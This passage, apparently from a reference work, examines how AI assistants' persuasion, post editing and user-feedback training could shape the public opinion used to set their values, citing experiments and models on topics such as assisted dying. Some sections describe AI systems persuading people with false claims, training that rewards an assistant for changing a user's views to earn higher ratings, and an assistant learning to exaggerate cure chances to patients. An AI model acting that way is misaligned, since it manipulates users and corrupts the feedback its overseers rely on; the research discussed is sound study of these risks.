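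Users can also leave, whereas a Greek citizen unhappy with the euro's interest rate would have had to move abroad. The possibility of losing customers gives companies a reason to care about what people want, much as elections do for governments. This pressure works best when customers can see what they dislike. Someone may cancel a subscription because an assistant is rude, but she is unlikely to notice that it mentions hospice care slightly less often than it used to. Many people also use AI systems that a bank, hospital or employer has chosen for them, so they cannot easily switch. And customers have influence in proportion to what they spend, so a large insurer would have far more than a patient.

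Despite their weaknesses, the European Union's institutions have an electorate, which AI companies lack. Treaties and laws determine who may vote for the European Parliament, whereas the organisers of the AI consultations decided for themselves whom to ask. They chose Americans in two cases and English readers from 19 countries in another. That choice can determine the result, because Irish and Dutch samples, for example, might well disagree about assisted dying. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that the public should also decide whose views count and by how much, perhaps through a council that takes advice from experts. But someone would have to choose the council, and no existing body clearly represents an assistant's users around the world.

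There is also no legislature behind the process. Voters who dislike a European law can complain to a member of the European Parliament or punish their national government, but people whose proposals OpenAI rejected have no one comparable to turn to. The threat of legislation still has some effect, as it does on a central bank, and OpenAI lists keeping its "license to operate" as a goal in the Model Spec. California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models, and Kolt and colleagues note that both refer to the risk of AI systems doing things that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them. Those are the cases on which the public agrees most, but the company still decides what an assistant should say to someone considering assisted dying.

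## How far does AI shape the opinions used to set its values?

Whatever the company in the survey example decides, its assistant will keep discussing assisted dying with people whose opinions may count in the next survey. Researchers have measured AI's effect on opinion and opinion's effect on AI, mostly in experiments designed to make these effects easy to see. No published study appears to have measured the complete feedback loop in real use, so we can only estimate its size from these separate measurements.

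### How much can one conversation change?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after discussing the subject in writing with an AI system. The researchers told the system which side to argue for and compared these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

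Averaged across the methods tested, a conversation with the AI system moved people 9.4 points towards the position it argued for, and moved those who had initially disagreed 15.2 points. The conversations lasted about nine minutes and changed opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message from the same system.

Facts, or claims that sounded factual, worked best. Telling the system to use facts and evidence moved people's opinions 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than one point.

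The researchers also compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. The newer version moved people 3.5 points further, apparently because OpenAI had trained it differently. They estimated that training a model with a hundred times more computing power would add only about 3.2 points. The newer version's claims were also less accurate. A company could therefore make its assistant more persuasive and less reliable while trying to improve something else.

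A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. Compared with a control group that chatted with an AI system about something non-political, the AI systems shifted participants' opinions by about 13 points. Randomly chosen online workers shifted them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers in an online persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3.

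The debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI system and studying what it would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was too small to rule out chance.

The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been speed. They wrote replies of about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the checkable claims in each conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

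This matters for the reflection test, which is whether people would accept an influence if they knew about it. Someone might be grateful to learn that an assistant had changed her mind by giving her a great deal of information, but she would probably feel differently if she also learned that much of it was wrong.

### What is left months later?

Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In September 2026, participants in the later study were asked to rate the same statements again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who did, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

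These figures give a rough idea of how much the assistant could have contributed to the company's 58 per cent. Suppose three in ten respondents had discussed assisted dying with it once, and it had argued as hard as the systems in the experiments. Average agreement among all respondents would be about 4 points higher if those conversations took place just before the survey, and about half a point higher if they took place five to ten months earlier. Points of agreement are not the same as percentages of people who say yes, but a single conversation per person months earlier could hardly have produced the whole majority, though it could still change the result of a nearly even vote.

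Nobody knows whether the effects of AI conversations on people's opinions accumulate over repeated use. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for future research. It may be the most important gap in the evidence, because people who use an assistant tend to use it again.

People may also change their opinions without changing their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that how much a conversation changed people's attitudes did not predict how much it changed their behaviour. Giving people a lot of information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the least effective way to get them to act, for example by signing a petition. Surveys mostly record attitudes, so an informative assistant could change the results its own company collects even if its users went on voting and campaigning as before.

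### Paid experiments and everyday use

The experiments probably overstate the effect of an ordinary conversation. Researchers told the AI systems to persuade people, while someone who asks an assistant about assisted dying usually gets something closer to a summary. The participants were also paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding conversations about politics outside a study.

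But everyday use differs from the experiments in ways that could increase AI's influence. Someone may trust an assistant that has helped with her tax return for two years more than one she encounters in an online study. She may also ask it about assisted dying because her father is ill and she is undecided, which is when an answer is likely to matter most. An assistant with tens of millions of users can also shift average opinion even if it barely changes each person's view.

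Averages can also hide opposite reactions. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes an experiment in which 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from political values. The chatbots changed attitudes overall, but the transcripts suggest that they convinced people with moderate views most easily and that some people with more extreme views became more entrenched. If this pattern holds generally, an assistant would mostly move undecided people, who often decide the result of a close survey.

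### When AI edits what people tell one another

An assistant can also reach people who never use it, because others use it to write. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models social media posts and arguments that people had written on contested topics. They told the models to improve the posts, or to turn the arguments into posts, while preserving the author's voice and meaning. They then used software to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

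The models kept shifting opinions in particular directions. In one set of topics, Gemma, a Google model, made posts more favourable to everything except atheism, including abortion and feminism. The main results include only edits that stayed on the author's side, because few people would publish a post that contradicted them. A favourable shift therefore made a supporter's post more enthusiastic or an opponent's milder.

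These shifts are a kind of tilt, which is the gap between the recorded target (here, the author's own meaning) and the position the deployed AI system conveys. A company could easily miss such a tilt if it only asked its assistant for an opinion, because the models' stated opinions correlated only moderately with their edits (0.41). On atheism, for example, the models gave a favourable opinion when asked but tended to make posts less favourable to it.

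The researchers adapted a standard mathematical model of social influence to see how such edits might spread. In each round, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of her starting opinion and the opinions her contacts seem to hold after the AI system has edited their posts. The AI system never learns from its users, so any change comes from its influence on them.

In the simplest version, everyone uses the AI system, everyone is equally stubborn, and people influence one another evenly. The eventual change in average opinion is then the AI system's one-off bias, meaning its average effect on people's starting opinions, multiplied by

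(1 − s) / (s + (1 − s) × p)

Here s is the weight people give their starting opinion, and p is how far the AI system pulls each post towards its own neutral point. If s is 0.3 and p is 0.1, the result is about 1.9, so a one-off bias of 5 points eventually moves the average by about 9.5. If people give their starting opinion less weight and s is 0.1, the same bias moves the average by almost 24 points.

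The researchers also ran simulations on real social networks, including one of about 80,000 Twitter accounts. In these simulations, 60 per cent of users let Gemma edit everything they posted about abortion, and the eventual shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The size of the shift depends on how the simulated people influence one another. The researchers measured the bias in Gemma's edits, but not any change in real people's opinions.

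The researchers also found a case where a company's instructions caused the tilt. The social media platform X has a feature that uses the AI model Grok to add background to posts. They reproduced it from X's published instructions and tested it on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. For pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of Grok's statements supported the post and 10 per cent opposed it. For pro-life posts, most supported the post and 4 per cent opposed it.

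The imbalance came mainly from one instruction, which told Grok to offer "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives." When the researchers removed it, they found no statistically significant bias. The posts were ten years old and all about one subject, so the result may not apply to the feature as a whole. But it suggests that a short instruction written by a company's staff can outweigh a lot of careful training.

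### How users' feedback changes an AI system

Opinion can also affect an AI system without a formal consultation, because developers may train it on feedback from its users, such as which of two answers they preferred. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) investigates what happens if people with different politics choose different assistants and each assistant learns from its own users.

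Some evidence suggests that people do choose this way. In an earlier experiment that Törnberg and his co-authors draw on, 1,884 Americans tried four AI systems and then picked one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money.

To test the effect of feedback, the researchers trained two copies of the same language model using feedback from simulated users. One copy's users were 90 per cent Democrats, and the other's were 90 per cent Republicans. Each user preferred the answer that was most popular with their party in real opinion surveys. The researchers then gave both copies 160 new questions on which the parties disagreed strongly.

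The researchers ran this experiment five times with each of three families of models. The two copies chose different answers on 41 per cent of the questions for Qwen, 21 per cent for GPT-OSS and 12 per cent for Mistral. In every run, the copy trained mainly by Democrats gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. Some of the effect spread between subjects. When the researchers left out all the training questions on a subject such as economic policy, the Qwen copies still disagreed on more than a third of the questions about it.

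The size of these gaps is a poor guide to commercial assistants, because the researchers chose an extreme mix of users and strong training to make any effect visible. With gentler training, the copies differed on only 3 to 4 per cent of questions for the two families they tested. Some of the disagreement may also be random, because the researchers did not measure how much copies trained on the same mix of users differ, though chance would not explain why the differences kept following party lines.

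Combining feedback from everyone largely prevented the split. In a separate test on a smaller Qwen model, the researchers replaced increasing shares of each copy's one-sided feedback with feedback from the whole survey population. The copies disagreed on 31.9 per cent of questions when none of the feedback was shared, 16.9 per cent when half was, and 3.8 per cent when all of it was. The researchers ran each condition only once, but disagreement fell steadily as more feedback was shared.

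Törnberg and colleagues point out that pooling raises the political question of whose preferences should define the shared target. If a company pooled feedback on assisted dying from all its users, the countries where the assistant was most popular would have the most influence. Pooling also doesn't correct a bias that every copy of the assistant shares, so a single assistant that everyone used would resemble the radio station that all 101 voters listened to.

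A company might instead train one assistant to answer people differently. In a small test, Mistral gave different answers to users who said they were Democrats and those who said they were Republicans on roughly a fifth of questions, while Qwen did so on 3 to 4 per cent. An assistant that agreed with everybody might reinforce the views on both sides without changing the survey average.

### Has anyone measured the whole loop?

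Törnberg and his co-authors combined the two parts of their argument in a computer simulation with 5,000 users and four AI systems. Users chose whichever system best fitted their politics, and each system learned from the users it attracted. Small differences between the systems often grew, but only when users cared enough about political fit and the systems learned quickly enough from feedback. A system that started slightly to the left or right usually stayed on that side. This loop depends on which assistant people choose, so it doesn't require their opinions to change. The researchers did not test whether real users would notice the differences that training created.

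Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied a loop in which opinions do change. They began with a mathematical model of people estimating an unknown quantity, each from their own evidence. An AI adviser combines everyone's beliefs and tells them the result. Each person treats this result as independent evidence, although it already reflects her own evidence, so she counts that evidence twice and becomes too confident. The adviser then learns from her inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone else.

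Whether the group reaches the right answer depends on the number of users, multiplied by how much the adviser trusts each user and by how much each user trusts the adviser. A trust of 1 means treating someone else's belief as being as reliable as one's own. The group eventually finds the right answer if the product is 1 or less, but grows ever more certain of a wrong one if it is more than 1. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 when both kinds of trust are slightly above 0.1. It doesn't necessarily exceed 1 in large groups, because people may trust a report less when it summarises millions of strangers.

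The adviser in this model favors no side, but the group still goes wrong because early errors become too entrenched for new evidence to correct. Assisted dying is partly a question of values, which may have no measurable right answer. But people's views on it also rest on factual beliefs, such as how often doctors misjudge how long a patient has to live, and a group could get stuck on a false one.

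The researchers then simulated the process on four topics from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One hundred copies of a small OpenAI model played members of the public, and another copy played the trusted authority. On all four topics, the simulated public ended up near one end of the range of opinion. The simulation shows that a loop can push opinion this way, but language models told to trust an authority may defer to it more readily than people do.

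Their only evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's models through another website over about a year. The researchers removed messages that looked automated, then analysed the range of concepts in what users wrote, especially concepts related to morality, politics and religion. If the loop were narrowing people's thinking, this range should shrink over time, and faster after OpenAI introduced versions trained on newer human data.

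The results were mixed. The range of value-related concepts narrowed among people using GPT-4 but widened among those using GPT-3.5. On the researchers' main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three version changes they could examine. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

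Even a clear result would not have shown that opinions were converging. Someone who asks ten questions about hospice care uses a narrower range of concepts than someone who asks about ten different subjects, whatever either of them believes. The researchers say they don't know why the drops happened, and OpenAI may not have trained its models on these conversations. They call for randomised trials with real people. So far, the evidence for the complete loop consists of mathematics, simulations and one ambiguous set of usage data.

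### A simple model of the loop

A small calculation can show what the size of the loop would depend on. The model here is this reference's own illustration, with made-up numbers. Let x be average support for a value, such as presenting assisted dying as a personal choice. Each round has three steps:

1. The company surveys the public and records x accurately.
2. It trains the assistant to match x, but the assistant conveys x + b, where b is the tilt.
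3. Public opinion moves a fraction L of the way towards the assistant and a fraction M of the way towards an outside anchor, A. The anchor is the level of support that other influences, such as family, religion and newspapers, would produce without the assistant.

Support in the next round is therefore:

next x = x + L × b + M × (A − x)

Suppose x and A both start at 45 per cent, L is 0.1 and the tilt is 5 points. If the anchor has no pull, so M is 0, support rises by half a point every round and reaches 65 per cent after 40 rounds. The company would do well on the input standard throughout, because its assistant would never be more than 5 points from what the public said it wanted.

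If M is 0.05, support rises more and more slowly and settles at 55 per cent. At that level, the assistant pushes opinion up by half a point each round and the anchor pulls it back by the same amount. The total shift is L × b / M, so halving the tilt or doubling the strength of the anchor halves the shift.

The persuasion experiments are a rough check on these numbers. Someone who starts at 50 and moves 13 points has gone about a quarter of the way to full agreement, but months later, when about 2 points of that shift remain, she is only 4 per cent of the way there. An L of 0.1 falls between the two, but it is probably too high for a whole population, since many people never discuss the subject with an assistant. The fading also suggests that something does pull people back towards their earlier views.

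The anchor works only if it stays fixed. If half of its pull comes from friends and media whose views have shifted along with everyone else's, support settles at 65 per cent instead of 55. The edited posts that Tsirtsis and his co-authors studied make this a realistic concern, because the same assistant may have edited a friend's message.

Without a tilt or an anchor, the average stays at 45 per cent however much influence the assistant has, but influence can reduce disagreement. If each person moves a tenth of the way towards the average every round, the spread of views falls to about 35 per cent of its original size after ten rounds. Someone who started 30 points below the average would then be about 10 points below it. The company's surveys would show no change in average support while many of the strongest objections faded.

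The tilt may also depend on public opinion. As the earlier example of human ratings showed, training can turn a narrow majority into a nearly uniform answer. Suppose the assistant always conveys full support when more than half the public is in favour, and none when less than half is. With L still at 0.1 and no anchor, public support that starts at 58 per cent reaches 85 per cent after ten rounds, while support that starts at 45 per cent falls to 16. The first survey would then matter far more than any later one.

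So far the tilt has been accidental, but someone could create one deliberately. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) is a purely theoretical analysis of rulers who need majority support and can pay to change public opinion, which AI may make much cheaper. In this model, a single ruler who is unsure which policy it will want next has a reason to move the public towards an even split, because changing the majority costs little when the public is divided 51 to 49. When two rivals take turns in power, each may instead prefer to push opinion far enough to one side that the other can't easily reverse it.

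In the simple model with no anchor, a company could use a tilt of only 5 points to turn 45 per cent support for a view into a majority in eleven rounds, and every survey along the way would be accurate.

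## Can results be judged once AI has shifted the judges' opinions?

If the company in the survey example dropped its survey and relied on results, it would still have to decide which results count as good. Schmidt takes this point from the political philosopher Furio Cerutti, who argued that performance can't legitimise an institution by itself, because people also need values that make the performance worth having. Her example is the Laval and Viking cases, in which the European Court of Justice limited trade unions' right to strike in order to protect free movement. Someone who cares most about an open European market could call these rulings a success, and someone who cares most about national labour protection could call them a disaster, even if they agreed on the rulings' effects.

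Output legitimacy therefore needs a source of values for judging results. If the company uses current opinion, and its assistant has helped to shape that opinion, the feedback loop affects the standard for judging results as well as the survey. The company could instead use the values people held before they used AI, or standards that don't depend on what people think.

### Public approval

Klingefjord and colleagues counted participants' opinions of the moral graph as evidence of output legitimacy. They said a full assessment would also need popular opinion about how models trained on the graph behave and affect society. Approval is a sensible check on a new system, but it becomes less informative the longer people use the system. If the assistant gradually raised support for presenting assisted dying as a personal choice, as in the simple model of the loop, approval of the assistant would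 probably rise too, even if no dying patient received better care.

Doubts about satisfaction as a measure of welfare are older than AI. Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), a paper about AI systems that change what people want, describes Elster's "adaptive preferences" as changes that people don't intend. Residents of a town without a hospice might come to say that they never wanted one, and a survey would find them content. An assistant that learned from their answers might stop mentioning hospices, giving the residents even less reason to ask for one.

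The economist Amartya Sen criticised the standard picture of people as self-interested agents who satisfy their preferences, and developed the capability approach, which judges how well people's lives are going by what they are able to do and be. On this approach, it matters whether the town's residents could get hospice care if they wanted it, even if they say they are content without it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) applies Sen's ideas to AI and argues that satisfying a preference a system induced is different from flourishing. It associates flourishing with commitments that people understand, endorse on reflection and can revise. An AI agent could fail someone by this standard if it faithfully pursued her stated goal but made it harder for her to reconsider that goal.

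The comparison with sour grapes has limits, because people, unlike the fox, may change their minds in response to a good argument. Suppose patients resent an assistant that tells them antibiotics won't cure a cold, and a year later most of them approve of it. They may have learned something. Approval figures look the same whether people have learned, given up hope of anything better or heard only one side.

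Training can make this worse. Suppose an assistant could give a woman an answer she would rate 6 out of 10, or change her views first and then give her an answer she would rate 9. If developers reward the assistant for her final rating, training will favor the second strategy, whether or not it is better for her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* warns that if developers ignore this kind of influence, ordinary training objectives are likely to make it the assistant's best strategy.

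Even when AI has not shifted people's opinions, their approval can be a poor measure of what is good for them. Gabriel points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that people's preferences may reflect entrenched discrimination, and that their behaviour reveals reliable preferences only about choices they actually face. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes between what benefits a person, what she thinks best overall, and the preferences a training method collects from her. A rater who picks the better of two answers on assisted dying may be judging only their quality as answers, so her choice is little evidence of whether either would help her if she were dying.

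### Values from before AI

The company could instead judge its assistant by the values people held before they used it. If someone held a view on assisted dying in 2021, the company would ask whether the assistant's answers are good by that view. Changing that person's view later would not improve the score. The company would need a record of people's earlier views, or people who have hardly used AI to stand in for everyone else, though they may still have read posts that an assistant edited.

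Even with a perfect record, it would be hard to compare people's judgements from before and after AI changed their opinions. Suppose a woman rated an answer 4 out of 10 before a year of conversations with the assistant and rates the same answer 8 afterwards. If her idea of a good answer has changed, the two numbers measure different things. The economist John Harsanyi's account of welfare under changing tastes needs the two judgements to be comparable, according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The same paper credits Elster with the points that it is unclear which perspective should count when preferences change, and that choosing for people risks paternalism. For example, if the company tells the woman that her old view is the real one, it overrules what she now thinks.

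Her old view may also have been worse. She may have changed her mind while nursing her father, and the assistant may have played only a small part. A standard that discarded everything people had learned since 2021 would lose the kind of experience that participants in the moral graph study valued, and it would preserve old prejudices. Some people will never have had adult opinions without AI. Someone who was 12 when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 turns 18 in 2028.

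The values people held before using the assistant are more useful for flagging possible problems than as a standard for judging results. If people would have approved of an answer both before and after using the assistant, the company doesn't need to decide which view counts. If they approve only afterwards, the company needs to find out why, which it can't learn from either set of ratings.

### Standards that don't follow opinion

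In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) want developers to stop treating aggregated preferences as the main target. They propose a "floor" that no majority can lower, which would require AI systems to be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above the floor, systems could adapt to local customs and to genuine disagreements about values, such as how to weigh economic growth against conservation.

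Kazeev and Phan argue that many people hold views that AI should not pass on. According to a UNICEF estimate they cite, about 30 per cent of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. In Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, roughly nine in ten survey respondents said that people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections. Kazeev and Phan regard tolerance of such practices as a rational adaptation to bad institutions, which is close to Elster's idea of adaptive preferences. An assistant judged by approval would help a graduate write to an uncle at the ministry about a job, and so help preserve the system that left the graduate no better option.

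They propose a test for each part of the floor that doesn't rely on approval:

- **Accuracy:** Developers can check predictions and confidence against what happens. For example, about 70 per cent of the claims to which a system gives a 70 per cent chance should turn out to be true.
- **Competence:** Evaluators choose a measure in advance, such as whether patients recover, and ignore how much people liked the advice.
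- **Honesty:** Auditors test whether the confidence a system expresses matches its internal probabilities, however someone words the question.
- **Lawfulness:** Evaluators ask whether a system respects rules that apply predictably to everyone, for instance by refusing to help with bribes or false evidence.

Kazeev and Phan treat competence as the goal and the other three as constraints. Suppose patients take their pills more reliably when an assistant exaggerates the chance of a cure. If developers rewarded only recovery, the assistant would learn to lie for the patients' own good. With honesty as a constraint, it could choose what to emphasise, as a tactful doctor does, but it couldn't exaggerate the chance of a cure.

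The floor has a clear advantage in a feedback loop, because persuading a million people that a wrong dose is right doesn't make it right. But someone has to choose the floor. Kazeev and Phan consider the objection that democratically negotiated norms have a legitimacy that a list of principles lacks. They reply that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that a fair process can produce bad norms. They also think a published floor is easier to contest than the preferences of whichever raters a company happened to hire. They respond to the charge that their floor is Western by conceding that any defence of it comes from some tradition, but say each part of the floor is held to a standard other than popular preference.

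These replies do separate accuracy from, say, views on gender roles. But even if the floor is a good standard, that doesn't give anyone the authority to impose it. Kazeev and Phan suggest publishing the floor with the reasons for it and letting affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They think this requires no new institution, because benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the floor in practice. Most voters have never heard of them, and could influence only the ones that governments run.

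Public opinion can also affect the parts of the floor that seem most independent of it. Kazeev and Phan measure competence against the user's goal, but the assistant may have helped to form that goal. They define lawfulness by how predictably rules apply, which avoids endorsing every statute but leaves open what the law should allow. If an assistant helped to swing a referendum on assisted dying, it would change which requests were lawful. Their standard of honesty also makes a small allowance for social norms, because they accept that users would abandon an assistant much stricter than the society around it.

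An accurate answer can still be one-sided. One answer on assisted dying could describe patients who died in pain that doctors couldn't relieve, and another could describe patients who felt pressure from their families. Every sentence in both might be true, but they would push readers in opposite directions. In the persuasion experiments, instructions to use facts and evidence moved people most, so a company can't assume that an accurate assistant is neutral.

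Basic rights are another possible fixed standard, and constitutions have long used them to limit majorities. They work well against clear abuses, such as an assistant that gives worse medical advice to members of one religion. But in the debate over assisted dying, one side appeals to the right to life and the other to a person's right to decide about her own body, so someone would still have to rank the two rights.

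### What citizens weigh

Researchers have also asked citizens how much they care about results. *The importance of input and output legitimacy in democratic governance* (Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski, 2019) reports a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features researchers vary at random. The 5,000 respondents, who lived in eight metropolitan areas in France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, chose between ways of governing such an area. These differed in the quality of their input, throughput and output and in how much authority they had. For example, one body might deliver good policies but give residents little say, while another might do the reverse.

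Output mattered most to people's choices. Better input and throughput also made an arrangement more attractive, largely regardless of how good its output was. This counts against "stealth democracy", the idea that citizens care about the substance of decisions and very little about procedure. Input, though not throughput, mattered somewhat more when a body had a lot of formal authority. If people apply the same reasoning to AI, good results will satisfy them less as assistants gain power over their lives.

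The design can't show how people recognise good output, because the researchers set its quality in each option. *Who supports metropolitan integration?* (Strebel, 2022) suggests that identity affects this judgement. It studies support for moving powers from local councils to bodies covering a whole metropolitan area, using what appears to be the same survey of 5,052 people in autumn 2015. People who identified strongly with their locality and supporters of nationalist parties were more sceptical, while material interests mattered less. These are correlations, but they make it doubtful that all residents would judge a new transport authority by the same results.

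People may also want a say mainly because it helps them get the results they prefer. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports a laboratory experiment in which participants, mostly students, earned money from a tedious task and owed 30 per cent of it in tax. The tax went to one of ten organisations, chosen at random unless participants paid for influence over the choice. The more influence they could have, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. But most of them also believed, correctly, that other people would choose organisations they themselves found acceptable. Engel concludes that they were using input to get the output they wanted. If that holds outside the laboratory, an assistant that changed which outcomes people want could also change how they judge participation.

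### People, AI systems and the European budget

*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) tested all three standards on decisions made with AI. In April 2019, 572 members of a German online panel read a short text about the EU's annual budget. Depending on the group, it said that politicians had decided the budget, that an AI system had decided it alone, or that politicians had approved an AI system's suggestions. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending. The researchers then measured perceived legitimacy on five-point scales.

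Respondents gave the politicians only about 1.9 out of 5 for input and rated the AI system about half a point lower. The combination of AI and politicians fell in between. On fairness and acceptance of the decision, the combination did as well as politicians alone, while the AI system alone scored about a third of a point lower. Respondents also rated the AI system's budget less likely than the politicians' to achieve goals such as protecting the environment (3.15 compared with 3.37), although the researchers had expected AI to do better on output.

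The budget was identical in every group, so it would have paid for the same railways and research whoever drew it up. Starke and Lünich infer that people's view of a decision can differ from its actual quality. More charitably, respondents may have been judging whether AI would make good budgets in general, much as Scharpf wants people to judge how an institution usually works. Even so, the differences between groups came from a paragraph about who decided, not from the spending.

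The differences were fairly small, and the sample was not representative. Panel members were unpaid volunteers, and about 59 per cent had a university-level education. The experiment took place more than three years before the release of ChatGPT, when few people had discussed politics with an AI system.

Later research is broadly compatible with these findings but addresses different questions. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) presents them alongside a 2024 survey in Portugal, which found that transparency and strong regulation were the most important sources of trust in AI in public administration. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), researchers varied how much people could express and see when groups made decisions with AI support. Participants who could see how others had voted tended to find the process legitimate, while some of those who could neither express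 a view nor see the votes thought it was a sham. One person's trust depended on the result, saying "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy". Neither study repeats the comparison between politicians, AI and a combination of the two, so it remains uncertain whether Germans would answer the same way today.

### Surveys record beliefs

These experiments all measure perceived legitimacy, which Engel thinks depends essentially on trust, because an ordinary voter can't verify how much influence she has. He lists building support for government among the ways AI could affect legitimacy. In Schmidt's account, politicians already build support without AI by appealing to people's values and explaining how their policies will benefit the community. An AI company could build support for itself in the same way through its assistant, which can answer a user's doubts about the company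 at any hour and at length.

Acceptance of AI decisions could rise over the next decade because AI systems become better at budgeting, because people get used to them, or because the systems persuade people to trust them. A survey that measures only approval could not separate these causes.

Questions about control have the same weakness. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) asked 1,201 people in the United Kingdom whether anonymous forces beyond their control make the decisions that affect their lives. This is a good way to find out how people feel. But someone whose views an assistant has changed without her noticing would have no reason to say yes, so a "no" is weak evidence that she is in control.

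Low approval can still be a useful warning. If people widely reject an assistant after using it for years, the company should take that seriously, since its influence would more likely have made them approve. For the same reason, high approval deserves more suspicion than low approval, unless rivals have been campaigning against the company.

### Where a results test still works

A results test works when changing public opinion would not change the verdict. Factual accuracy meets this condition most clearly, because evaluators can check claims against clinical trials, court records or later events, as long as they don't rely on the assistant to tell them what those sources say.

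Physical safety can also be judged when nearly everyone counts the outcome as harm. Hospitals can count poisonings and engineers can count collapsed scaffolds without asking about anyone's political views. A safer product can still serve some people better than others, so evaluators need to look at who gets hurt as well as how many.

The test becomes less reliable when one harm has to be weighed against another. Engel and colleagues gave four leading language models three dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. All four models were more willing than human participants to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley. Claude was very reluctant to push someone off a bridge or sacrifice one patient for five others, while the other three models were willing. Someone who judges by the number of deaths would prefer those three models' answers, but someone who thinks it wrong to kill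 an innocent person would prefer Claude's, even though more people would die.

Results are even harder to judge for assisted dying, because people disagree about whether the death itself is a harm. The same difficulty affects answers on abortion, immigration and how to raise children, where an AI assistant may have altered the values people need to judge the results.

An assistant might tell a terminally ill woman which countries allow assisted dying, how often doctors misjudge the time a patient has left, and how to reach a palliative care team that night. The company can defend those parts of the reply as accurate and useful. If the same reply presents the decision as a purely personal choice, the company can't defend that in the same way, because whether it helps her depends on one's view of assisted dying.

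## Can a fair process correct for opinions that AI has shaped?

If results can't show that the assistant should present assisted dying as a personal choice, the company could go back to its process and hope that a careful procedure will detect the assistant's influence. The five throughput criteria would detect only part of that influence, because they mostly apply to what happens to a preference after someone has expressed it. The company can do better if it also examines how it has influenced the people it consults. But this means looking at where their preferences come from, which adds a form of origin test to the throughput standard.

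### What each criterion would notice

The simple model of the loop lets us check the criteria one at a time. With no anchor, a constant 5-point tilt raised support from 45 to 65 per cent over 40 rounds, even though every survey was accurate.

Transparency has the best chance of exposing the tilt. If the company published the survey result of 45 per cent next to an outside tester's finding that the assistant conveys 50, anyone could see the gap. Readers would learn how far the assistant leans, but not how far it has moved their opinions. Publishing only the survey questions and the assistant's written principles would not be enough, because the tilt appears only in what the assistant tells people. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, point out that a manipulative system could be fully transparent about its mechanisms and still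 undermine deliberation. In the simple model, publishing the tilt reduces the drift only if users then discount what the assistant tells them or the company corrects the tilt.

Inclusiveness does much less to correct for the assistant's influence. Suppose the company balances its sample by age, region, religion and party, but the assistant has moved every group up by 5 points. The result is still 5 points too high. Inclusiveness would help if the organisers also balanced the sample by exposure, so that they could compare heavy users with people who had hardly used the assistant. Schmidt's definition doesn't require this, because it concerns which interests are heard.

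Openness can bring in views that the assistant has not shaped, and these can limit the drift in public opinion. But a hospice association's letter to the company doesn't reverse the drift by itself, because the public never reads it. The association has to argue its case in public or persuade the company to correct the assistant's tilt.

Accountability depends on who judges the company. Schmidt and Wood note that unelected bodies usually answer to a forum of experts. Suppose the company answers to a panel of its users instead. By the fortieth round, average support is 65 per cent and the assistant conveys 70, so most panel members hear something close to their own opinion and have no reason to complain. Experts may have changed their minds too, but a forum can still hold the company to account if it has something other than its members' opinions to judge by. An auditor who now supports assisted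 dying because of the assistant can still see that the survey recorded 45 per cent and the assistant conveyed 50.

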